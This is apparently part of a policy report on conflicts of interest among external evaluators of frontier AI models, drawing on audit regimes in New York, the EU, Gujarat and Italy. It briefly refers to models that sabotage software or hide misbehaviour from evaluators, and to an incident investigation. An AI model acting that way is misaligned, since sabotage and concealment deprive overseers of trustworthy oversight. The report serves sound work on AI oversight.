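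## Do conflicts of interest change who is chosen and what is found?

An evaluator with the right expertise can still produce an unreliable report if it has a reason to go easy on the developer. Conflicts of interest probably affect some evaluations of frontier models, but there is very little direct evidence. The best evidence comes from one team of investigators, who admitted that concern about developers' reactions influenced how they wrote their report. Nobody has shown that a developer picked an evaluator because it expected leniency.

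New York City and the EU have more experience with audits in which the company picks and pays the auditor. Research on New York's system suggests that requiring auditors to be independent achieves little if companies also decide whether they need an audit.

### Picking a lenient evaluator, or softening a harsh one

Bias can enter when the developer selects an evaluator or when the evaluator writes its report. Suppose ten honest evaluators could review a developer's argument that its model is safe. They weigh evidence differently, so four would accept the argument and six would reject it. With an evaluator chosen at random, the developer would have a 40% chance of a favourable report. A developer that knew their views could guarantee a favourable report by picking one of the four, even though that evaluator would report its honest judgement.

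Now suppose the draw is random, but two of the six critics would soften their conclusions to stay on good terms with the developer. The chance of a favourable report rises to 60%, although the developer had no say in the choice.

A right to publish without the developer's approval, such as METR has at Anthropic, helps prevent softened reports. It doesn't prevent biased selection, because a lenient evaluator will still publish a lenient view. This bias can be unintentional, since a developer may find it easier to work with people who share its assumptions and invite them back.

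### How each tie could act

Fees are the most obvious source of conflict, and their effect depends more on their share of the evaluator's income than on their size. An audit fee of $300,000 is 30% of annual revenue for a firm that earns $1 million, but 0.3% for one that earns $100 million, so the smaller firm has much more reason to avoid upsetting the client. A developer that pays for its evaluations can also reward a lenient evaluator with more work.

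Free use of a developer's models can be worth a lot to an evaluator, though it seems less likely than money to create a conflict of interest because it can't be used to pay salaries. METR had already received free credits for its research by the time of its early pilots, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. The $400,000 of credits that OpenAI provided for the Hugging Face investigation equals about 3% of the contributions METR received in 2024. Without those credits, the investigators would have had to raise the money or analyse fewer transcripts.

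An evaluator's other business with the developer can matter more than the evaluation fee. A consultancy that helps companies adopt a developer's products would lose sales if it reported a serious fault in those products. The developer is also likely to think of an existing partner first when it needs an evaluator.

Owning shares in a developer gives an evaluator a direct interest in its success. Owning shares in a competitor could make the evaluator too harsh. Anthropic's ban covers only equity in the company under evaluation, so it would let someone with OpenAI shares evaluate Anthropic.

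An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to impress it, while one who used to work there may feel loyalty to old colleagues or hold a grudge. Former employees also know where to look for problems.

Evaluators and developers can share funders too. A donor with a large investment in a developer might press an evaluator to go easy on that developer, or give to evaluators whose views are good for the investment. A shared funder could also favour one developer over its competitors, so an evaluator that is harsh on one company may still be biased towards another.

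The fear of losing future access affects even an unpaid evaluator with no shares or business deals. This conflict of interest may be the hardest to remove while developers decide who gets access, because an evaluator who refused access would have to give up much of the work.

### What the EU code means by independence

Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* calls for developers to use "independent external evaluators". The code's glossary defines these as evaluators that do not depend on the developer, its subsidiaries or its associates for their finances, operations or management, and that are free from the developer's control when they reach conclusions or make recommendations.

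The definition forbids dependence and control, but not every tie. An evaluator can probably accept a fee, but the definition doesn't specify how much of its income the fee can make up before the evaluator counts as financially dependent. It is also unclear how the definition applies to an employee's private shares.

"Operational dependence" is hard to apply to embedded evaluators, who use the developer's offices, laptops and models. If using these counted as dependence, no embedded evaluator could qualify. A more sensible reading is that the evaluator must be able to run its own organisation without the developer's help, even though it needs the developer's cooperation for a particular job.

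#### Accenture

According to Tom's Guide, Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic dates from a partnership announced in December 2025, nine months before Anthropic chose Accenture as a paid evaluator. The companies' press releases about the evaluation did not mention the potential conflict. When NPR asked about it, Accenture referred to the press releases, and Anthropic did not respond.

ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Anthropic explained its choice by saying Accenture's understanding of how businesses use AI informs its approach to safety. That expertise is relevant because a model can behave differently inside a bank's software than in a laboratory test. But Accenture gained at least some of it by selling the kind of services that now create the conflict of interest.

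Accenture is one of the world's largest consultancies and probably doesn't depend on Anthropic's money, so it could pass the financial part of the EU test. Outsiders can't yet judge whether Accenture is free from Anthropic's control, because the companies haven't published Faculty's reporting terms. Even if Accenture passes both parts, it has a commercial reason to evaluate Claude leniently, because a report that Claude sabotages software would make Claude harder to sell.

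The partnership is not exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers. This should make Accenture less dependent on any one developer, but it could also give the company a reason to build a reputation as an evaluator that developers are comfortable working with.

#### Goodfire

The Information reported that OpenAI was interested in buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it believed it could be more valuable without the deal. Thezvi treats the refusal as evidence about Goodfire's motives. Turning down so much money suggests that its owners care about something besides a quick sale. But Goodfire could still accept a later offer, and a public quarrel with OpenAI might remove a likely buyer.

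Goodfire declined OpenAI's offer to buy it, so the offer doesn't make it dependent on OpenAI or cause it to fail the EU test, though ownership by OpenAI would. OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire may also have affected the choice of Goodfire as an evaluator, because a company that wants to buy a firm presumably already admires its methods. Goodfire's job of helping OpenAI fix the models it examines is a more immediate conflict.

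#### METR

METR refuses payment from AI companies and their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Of the three, it most clearly avoids financial dependence. Critics such as David Sacks object to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, which refusing payment doesn't remove. NPR reports that METR recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills a project needs against possible bias.

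In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found the company's argument about automated research inadequate. This is some evidence that these ties don't make METR lenient towards Anthropic, but one critical review can't rule out that METR would have been harsher without them.

Few evaluators can refuse payment as METR does. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that AI companies contribute to a pooled fund. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). If evaluators had to refuse all company money, the field might depend on a few wealthy donors, whose own investments would then need scrutiny.

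### The open letter on commercial ties

On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. More than 200 people had signed by October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

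AFP reports three minimum conditions for evaluators: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, it should have no other significant commercial business with them, and it should not accept any payment or reward that depends on what it finds.

The letter would let an evaluator charge a normal fee, so it doesn't require all evaluators to work as METR does. Its condition on other business is stricter than the EU code's, because a large firm can have a valuable contract with a developer without depending on it. Accenture would probably fail this condition unless it could show that its joint business group with Anthropic was insignificant. METR appears to meet all three conditions.

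Neither AFP nor Tom's Guide reports a reply from Anthropic or Accenture to the point about commercial business. Anthropic's October requirements address part of the letter by barring evaluators from depending on the company financially or operationally. But Accenture could meet them and still keep the business group. OpenAI has said that assessors and developers should disclose conflicts, which is easier than avoiding them.

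An earlier open letter aimed to reduce developers' control over selection. In March 2024, researchers asked AI companies to let independent reviewers handle applications for access to study their models, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). This was partly out of concern that companies were choosing their own evaluators. A researcher whose views a company found awkward could then get access if the reviewers approved. The proposal was less suited to embedded work, because an embedded evaluator needs a desk and staff time as well as an account.

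### The evidence from AI itself

The most direct evidence of pressure on reporting comes from the Hugging Face investigation. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they acknowledge that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies. They worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. These concerns affected their judgement when they drafted, edited and redacted the report, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

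The investigators corrected the draft and changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, to protect its intellectual property. The private report contained more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

We can't tell how much this altered readers' impression of the attack. Some edits may have made the report more accurate, and the investigators had a public-spirited reason to want developers to stay willing to invite outsiders. But a change of emphasis or tone can make an incident seem less serious even if every fact remains. A trusted reader could compare the two versions and publish a short opinion on whether the differences mattered.

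The evidence on selection is even weaker, because critical reports from invited evaluators don't show what uninvited evaluators would have found. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether an evaluator softened or withheld a negative finding. Evaluators who lost work because of a harsh report may also be unwilling to complain if they hope to work with the developer again.

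A statistical test of whether reports are more favourable when the developer picks the evaluator would need far more evaluations than the field now produces. Researchers would need about 97 evaluations by evaluators the developer picked and 97 by evaluators someone else picked to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 60% favourable reports at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting them would take between three and ten years at 20 to 60 evaluations a year, which is roughly the demand under the EU code. The evaluations in the two groups would also need to be similar enough to compare.

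A smaller study could ask several evaluators to examine the same evidence without knowing each other's conclusions. If those with close ties to the developer consistently reached more favourable verdicts, this would suggest bias but not prove it, because they may also understand the developer's systems better.

### New York's audits of hiring algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify job applicants. The employer or the company that sells the tool can pick and pay the auditor.

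The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and for racial and ethnic groups. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. US employment regulators have long used 0.8 as a rough warning line. The law doesn't require employers to stop using a tool with a ratio below 0.8.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5%, and transparency notices from 13. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

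The high scores could mean that the tools were fair or that the auditors were lenient. But the law also largely lets employers decide whether it covers their tool, so an employer that got a bad result could stop using the tool, or conclude that the law didn't apply and publish nothing. The study therefore can't show that choosing the auditor biased the results, or how many of the employers that published nothing broke the law. It does show that published audits can look reassuring because unfavorable ones go unpublished.

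*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing system. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and the companies that sold the tools. People also disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and the study identified four roles that auditors played. The law requires no licence or test of competence, so a cautious statistician and a firm that merely runs the standard calculation can both call themselves independent auditors.

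Enforcement did little to make up for this. New York City reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases (*Enforcement of Local Law 144*, 2025).

### The EU's audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an independent audit at least once a year. The company chooses and pays the auditor. It must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, and later publish the report. The audits check whether the company meets its legal duties, including assessing and reducing the risks its service poses to society.

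The EU's rules on auditors are much more detailed than New York's.

| Subject | New York City, Local Law 144 | EU, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial interests | No direct or material indirect interest in the employer or the tool's seller | Auditor must be independent and have no conflicts of interest |
| Other work | Auditor can't have helped use, develop or distribute the tool | No related non-audit services for 12 months before and after the audit |
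| Fees that depend on the result | No specific rule | Prohibited |
| Rotation | None | No more than ten consecutive years with the same company |
| Competence | No specific qualification | Proven expertise in risk management, and technical competence |

The ban on related services protects the auditor from having to criticise its own advice, and stops a company from promising a consulting contract in return for a favourable report. But it covers only services related to the matters under audit, so a large accounting firm can still advise the same company on unrelated subjects.

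*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) examines the legal framework for these audits and early signs from the auditing industry. It warns that traditional auditors could reduce ambitious technical work to standard procedures, and that subcontracting and tight deadlines could weaken it further. The concern is partly about competence, since a firm with excellent financial auditors may have few people who can examine a recommendation algorithm. The paper is a legal analysis and a forecast, so it doesn't measure whether auditors have been lenient.

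The audit opinions can't settle that question either, because a platform normally has only one auditor a year, so there is no second opinion on the same evidence. Researchers could compare the auditors' findings with those of the European Commission, which also investigates platforms, but they would have to allow for the Commission's stronger powers and for differences in the periods and duties examined.

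### What carries over to frontier AI

Frontier developers have more room to influence a result than New York's employers do. An impact ratio is a fixed calculation, although someone still has to choose the data. Reviewing a safety argument takes more judgment, because the evaluator has to decide which weaknesses matter and how strongly to state them. Independence rules that failed to produce a trustworthy system in New York may therefore be even less adequate for frontier models.

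The New York study also suggests that regulators should record every evaluation a developer commissions, including those it abandons. Otherwise a developer could ask three evaluators for an early opinion and continue only with the one whose opinion is most favorable. Under the Illinois law, large frontier developers will have less freedom to avoid an audit than New York employers have, but they will still choose the auditor.

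The EU's rule on related services might not cover Accenture's deal with Anthropic, because a lawyer could argue that helping businesses adopt Claude is unrelated to testing it for sabotage. The open letter deals with this better because it covers any significant commercial business. A version of Article 37 for frontier AI should do the same, since almost any safety finding can affect sales of a general-purpose model.

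### Safeguards and what they cost

Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard terms that stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

Disclosure takes little effort and should come first. A useful disclosure would give the percentage of the evaluator's income that comes from the developer, the value of any free credits, and the team's shareholdings and recent employers. AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, already includes questions about conflicts. But readers can't easily judge how much less to trust a report whose author has a friend at the company, so disclosure works best alongside limits on the most serious ties.

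Cooling-off periods reduce the temptation to please a future employer. California's new law sets one only for people who move from the company to the auditor, while Brundage and colleagues want them for moves in both directions. But a researcher who can't join a leading developer for a year after an evaluation may decide not to become an evaluator. Shorter periods for junior staff, or paid leave for senior ones, would reduce this deterrent.

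Limits on other services would force firms such as Accenture to choose between selling a developer's products and evaluating its models. Accenture could instead separate Faculty from the joint business group, with different managers and no bonuses linked to sales. This would keep more evaluators available, but Faculty would still belong to a company that profits when Claude sells well. A strict limit seems reasonable for judgements about whether a model is safe to release, while separation may be enough for a narrow technical test that others can repeat.

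Rotating evaluators would break up overly close relationships with developers, but it is hard to do with so few specialists. If only three organisations can investigate hidden misbehaviour, the developer will soon be back with the first. Each new team would also need time to learn the developer's systems. Rotating the people who lead an evaluation would lose less knowledge than replacing the whole organisation. American accounting rules take this approach for listed companies, whose lead audit partner must change after five years.

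Standard terms deal with selection more directly. If every evaluator received the same access, time and publication rights, a developer couldn't attract a friendly evaluator with generous terms or put off a critic with poor ones, but it could still choose the friendly evaluator. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want a non-profit body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. This body could re-examine a random sample of evaluations, which would give evaluators a reason to fear being too lenient as well as too harsh.

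#### Experts who own shares

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be deeply expert and free from commercial influence, but a total ban on shareholdings could leave too few people who are both. Developers often pay staff partly in shares, so former employees may hold equity worth more than an evaluator would earn in years.

Suppose 12 people have the skills to examine a model for hidden sabotage. Five own OpenAI shares, four own Anthropic shares and three own neither. If evaluators may not hold shares in any AI company, only three people can examine either developer. If the ban covers only shares in the company under evaluation, seven can examine OpenAI and eight can examine Anthropic, but some of them own shares in the other company and would profit from the evaluated company's troubles.

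Selling the shares would remove the conflict, but owners of shares in a private company often can't sell when they want to. If OpenAI and Anthropic list on the stock market, selling should become easier once any initial restrictions expire. Listing would also make small holdings through pension and index funds common, so a sensible rule would exempt those and focus on stakes large enough to affect someone's judgement.

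Until then, an evaluator could let shareholders explain systems and suggest tests but not take part in the final verdict. The team would have to disclose their role, and someone without shares would need to know enough to challenge their advice. When the decision is whether to release a model with potentially catastrophic abilities, the people who write the verdict should own no shares in the developer or its direct competitors, even if this slows the evaluation. Applying this rule only to them would exclude much less of the field's expertise than applying it to everyone who contributes.

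## Would it work better if someone else chose the evaluator?

Evaluation would probably work better if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator, as long as whoever chooses can tell which evaluators are competent. The best evidence comes from factories in India, where pollution auditors reported much more truthfully once the factories no longer chose or paid them. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI evaluators, who are far scarcer and whose findings are harder to check.

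### The experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for industrial plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

The system had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to get a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports.

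Despite these rules, plants could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees, according to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study's sample, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $850), so some auditors probably skipped measurements. Many of the most reputable auditors had scaled back or closed their audit businesses because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

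The researchers studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly placed 233 plants in a modified scheme and left the rest under the old one. In the modified scheme, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditors from a central pool. Independent experts then repeated the measurements from a random 20% of visits, usually within days. These "back-checks" showed whether the auditor had reported the true level of pollution.

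Auditors in the modified scheme received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year. In the second year, the most accurate third received 52,500 rupees and the least accurate third 35,000.

Under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings for particulates, the fine dust in chimney gases, fell just below the legal limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Under the modified scheme, the figures were 39% and 14%. The gap between reported and true readings fell from 54 percentage points to 25, so false reports became much less common but did not disappear.

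Plants in the modified scheme also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a standard measure of organic pollution in their waste water was around 150 milligrams per litre, half the level under the old scheme. Their average particulates were under 200 parts per million, compared with over 250 under the old scheme, but still above the limit of 150. In another part of the study, the regulator more than doubled its own inspections of randomly chosen plants. According to a preliminary analysis, this did not significantly reduce pollution.

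#### Which change made the difference?

The experiment can't show whether random assignment, central payment or back-checks mattered most, because every plant in the modified scheme got all three. Auditors also earned more than the average of 24,000 rupees that plants under the old system reported paying. They may have become honest because the plant could no longer replace them, because they feared exposure, or because they could afford to do the work.

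*Auditors' Conflict of Interest* (Barone, Conti and colleagues, 2020) points out that nobody can isolate the effect of random assignment in the experiment. A government that copied only the lottery, which is the cheapest part, might therefore get a much smaller benefit. People who cite the experiment don't always allow for this limit. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a review of audit systems in other industries, presents the experiment as evidence about who pays the auditor.

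### Italy's lottery for town auditors

Italy provides evidence about random selection without the other changes. Until 2012, town councils chose the professionals who audited their accounts. Now officials draw three names from a regional list for each post, offer it to the first person, and keep the other two as replacements. Auditors serve three-year terms, and the new system took effect in each town when its auditor's term ended, so researchers could compare towns that switched early with those that switched later.

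The lottery broke many local ties. The share of auditors who were reappointed fell from 57% to almost zero. Vannutelli (2022) found in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* that the share who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to less than 1%.

The studies' findings conflict on what happened next. Barone and colleagues found that towns reported smaller budget surpluses and more financial distress. They interpret this as a sign that auditors had stopped hiding bad figures. Accounts in central and southern Italy also showed fewer statistical signs of made-up numbers. Vannutelli, by contrast, found that surpluses rose by 8% and that towns repaid more debt and collected much more property tax.

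The two papers use different comparison groups, which may explain some of the disagreement. Barone and colleagues include regions that the reform didn't cover, while Vannutelli leaves them out because they set their own financial rules. Both papers conclude that the lottery made auditors more independent, and find larger effects in places where auditors were probably under more pressure. But there is reason to be cautious about that conclusion, because one paper draws it from accounts getting better and the other from accounts getting worse.

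Both competence and independence mattered in Italy. Only experienced auditors could enter the draw for towns with more than 5,000 people, and Vannutelli found larger improvements where the auditor had more expertise. In smaller towns, the improvement came mainly from auditors who were new to municipal work but had as much general accounting experience as the others. This suggests a lottery can bring in good newcomers if they already have the basic skills.

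### Who could choose for AI?

An outside body rarely chooses a private auditor. Raji and colleagues surveyed 13 American audit schemes, for products ranging from toys to medicines. In all nine that used private auditors, the audited organisation chose and paid them. In the other four, a regulator was in charge and public employees did the work.

The table shows five ways to take the choice away from AI developers, at least in part.

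| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fund's managers | Developers, through the fund | Developers, unless a law compels them to take part |
| Lottery | Chance, from an approved list | A fund, a government or the developer | Evaluators, and developers if the rules allow objections |
| Appointment under the EU AI Act | The European Commission | Probably the Commission | Developers, but they risk a fine |
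| Contractor named by a government institute | The institute | Not specified in the US example | Developers |
| Insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | Developers, by going without cover or changing insurer |

#### A pooled fund

In July 2025, Tech Policy Press proposed a pooled fund, the AI Assessment Fund, that would collect 0.05% of each leading company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund and select and pay the evaluators.

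Ten million dollars would be enough to begin with. It would buy between 16 and 33 of the most limited audits Brundage and colleagues describe, at the prices they estimate. A shortage of specialists would probably limit the number of audits before a shortage of money did.

The plan relies on companies to join and keep paying. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* instead proposes compulsory fees, like those American drug companies pay towards the review of their medicines. Neither companies nor evaluators would help govern the resulting fund. One of the paper's authors is Rumman Chowdhury, whose company Humane Intelligence could receive work from such a fund. But the paper's example of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts, shows why voluntary funding is unreliable. Meta put $130 million into a trust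 for the board, yet the board still relies on Meta to top it up.

A fund would also have a lot of power over evaluators. They would all have a reason to please its managers, and if the managers cared mainly about biological weapons, evaluators who studied deception might struggle to get work. The fund should therefore publish its reasons for each choice and let a separate body review them.

#### A lottery

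In a lottery, nobody chooses the evaluator, but somebody still has to decide who can enter. California's planned register would be a poor list to draw from because registration doesn't require a test of competence. A lottery also only selects the evaluator, so it needs separate funding and some way to make developers accept the result.

#### Appointment by a regulator

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if it lacks the information to judge whether the developer is complying with the law, or if it wants to investigate a serious risk. It can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

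This arrangement gives developers less room to refuse than the other four. But the Commission's power is meant for cases where it has doubts or needs to investigate, not for routine tests before every release. The Commission also needs enough expertise to choose the right experts.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a bank or other regulated firm to undergo a review by a "skilled person". Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. An AI regulator could similarly appoint evaluators at the developer's expense, but it would need a clear rule for when to order a review.

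#### A contractor named by a government institute

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers. According to Scale AI, developers of any size could ask it to test their models, then choose whether to share the results with the institute and its foreign counterparts. This would save governments from building large testing facilities of their own.

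The government had chosen Scale AI as the tester, but developers could still avoid the tests or keep bad results private. Scale AI also had a commercial interest in staying on good terms with developers that might buy its data. In June 2025 Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI and hired its chief executive, which tied Scale AI much more closely to a developer it might have tested.

The arrangement doesn't seem to have changed how the leading companies find evaluators. In 2026 the US centre was testing models itself under voluntary agreements, and Scale AI was not among the evaluators OpenAI named for Astra. Future agreements of this kind should end automatically if a developer buys a large share of the contractor.

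#### Selection by insurers

Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate evaluations, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Combining insurance with inspection is an old idea. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association grew into the first of Germany's TÜV safety inspection bodies.

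Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they recommend no single model because there is so little evidence. Two co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has an interest in AI insurance.

An insurer's interests match the public's only up to the limit of the policy. If a policy covers $500 million and an accident causes $50 billion of damage, the insurer bears 1% of the loss. It would have good reason to check for common faults that lead to many claims, but much less reason to pay for an expensive search for a rare catastrophe. Developers also might not buy the insurance unless the law made them liable for the damage or required them to be insured.

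### Would the Gujarat result carry over?

One obstacle is that evaluations are harder to check than pollution readings. In Gujarat, an expert could return to the same chimney and measure again, but no equivalent measurement shows whether a developer's safety argument is sound. A second team could repeat one in five evaluations, as in Gujarat, but if the teams disagreed, it might not be clear which was right.

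Planting faults, as suggested earlier for proficiency tests, would give a clearer answer. Duflo and colleagues discuss a theoretical proposal to test monitors by secretly changing what they should find, for example by adding $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports it. They thought it would be impractical to ask factories to pollute more. This would be easier in AI, because a regulator could slip a doctored model or safety report in among an evaluator's real jobs. An evaluator that didn't know which job was the test would have a reason to do them all carefully.

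The benefit may also be smaller for AI. Gujarat's auditors were private firms that competed on price, and many of their reports were false. Duflo and colleagues suspected that their reform would matter less for the state's largest plants, partly because the auditors there were mostly non-profit institutions with reputations to protect, but they had no data on those audits. METR and SecureBio are more like these institutions than like a firm selling reports below cost. Having an independent party choose the evaluator might therefore matter more where a developer would otherwise hire a commercial partner.

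Honest reports changed the factories' behaviour because the regulator could fine or close the factories. An AI developer that received a critical report from an assigned evaluator might release its model anyway. The public would still learn more than from a lenient report, but developers would have the same reason to respond as the factories only if somebody had the power to delay a release.

The shortage of AI evaluators is the most serious difference from Gujarat. More certified auditors volunteered for the modified scheme there than the researchers needed, and almost any of them could measure dust. Suppose an approved list contains 30 AI evaluators, and six can test for biological risk. About 80% of the time, a simple lottery would assign a biological risk test to an evaluator who couldn't do it.

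### A lottery among qualified evaluators

The obvious compromise is to draw only from evaluators qualified for the risk in question. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that evaluators qualify for defined categories of work, which would make this easier. A joint team could also qualify, with one organisation responsible for the result.

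Three available evaluators is a reasonable minimum for each list, since Italy draws three names for each post. If each qualified evaluator is free and has no conflict of interest half of the time, a list of nine has about a 91% chance of having at least three available. If each is available 70% of the time, a list of six has about a 93% chance. These figures assume that evaluators' schedules are unrelated, which is optimistic because release dates cluster.

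The EU code covers four main risks, so the lists would need 24 to 36 places in total. One organisation could fill places on more than one list, but the field has only a few dozen organisations, and many of them don't do this kind of work. So lotteries for all four risks are probably not feasible yet.

It would be sensible to start the draw with cybersecurity, which already has a large industry of security testers, although many would need to learn how to test AI models. In biology, the draw might often include only one or two evaluators. Until that list grows, it would be better for a public body to appoint the best available specialist and explain its choice.

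### Security and continuity

Developers have a strong objection to showing an unreleased model to an evaluator they didn't choose. If the evaluator leaked something, the developer would suffer for someone else's choice. Changing evaluators regularly would also expose the developer's secrets to more people. With four evaluations a year, each by a different team of six, 24 people would see confidential material instead of six.

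Most of the security checks could happen before the draw. Evaluators would have to pass them to get on the list, and the developer could supply the room and the computers. Some security risk would remain, as it does with the developer's current evaluators.

Developers would still want a right to refuse an evaluator, but that right could bias the selection. In the earlier example of ten honest evaluators, a random draw gave the developer a 40% chance of a favourable report. If the developer knew their views and could reject one evaluator without giving a reason, it could reject a critic and draw again, which would raise the chance to 67%. Developers should therefore have to give a specific reason, such as a past leak or a business tie to a competitor, and a neutral body should decide whether it is good enough.

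The other objection is that each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems. Raji and colleagues call the evidence on compulsory rotation mixed, but in a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient towards places they had inspected before. When American companies changed their lead financial auditor, corrections to past accounts increased during the next two years, which suggests that the new lead auditors had found old mistakes.

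Fixed terms would keep some of the benefits of both. A lottery could assign an evaluator to a developer for three years, as in Italy. The evaluator would have time to learn the developer's systems but couldn't win a renewal by being lenient. This would tie up scarce specialists for longer, so each evaluator should be free to serve more than one developer. Developers might also try to regain control, as Italy's larger towns did in 2019 when they won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

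Developers could keep the evaluators they trust and accept one more that they didn't choose. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) goes further and proposes early access for a group of auditors, none selected by the developer. A single assigned evaluator would be easier to arrange than a group and less disruptive before a release. If it worked separately from the developer's chosen evaluator, with the same access and time, comparing their reports would begin to provide evidence, currently lacking in the AI field, on whether it matters who chooses.
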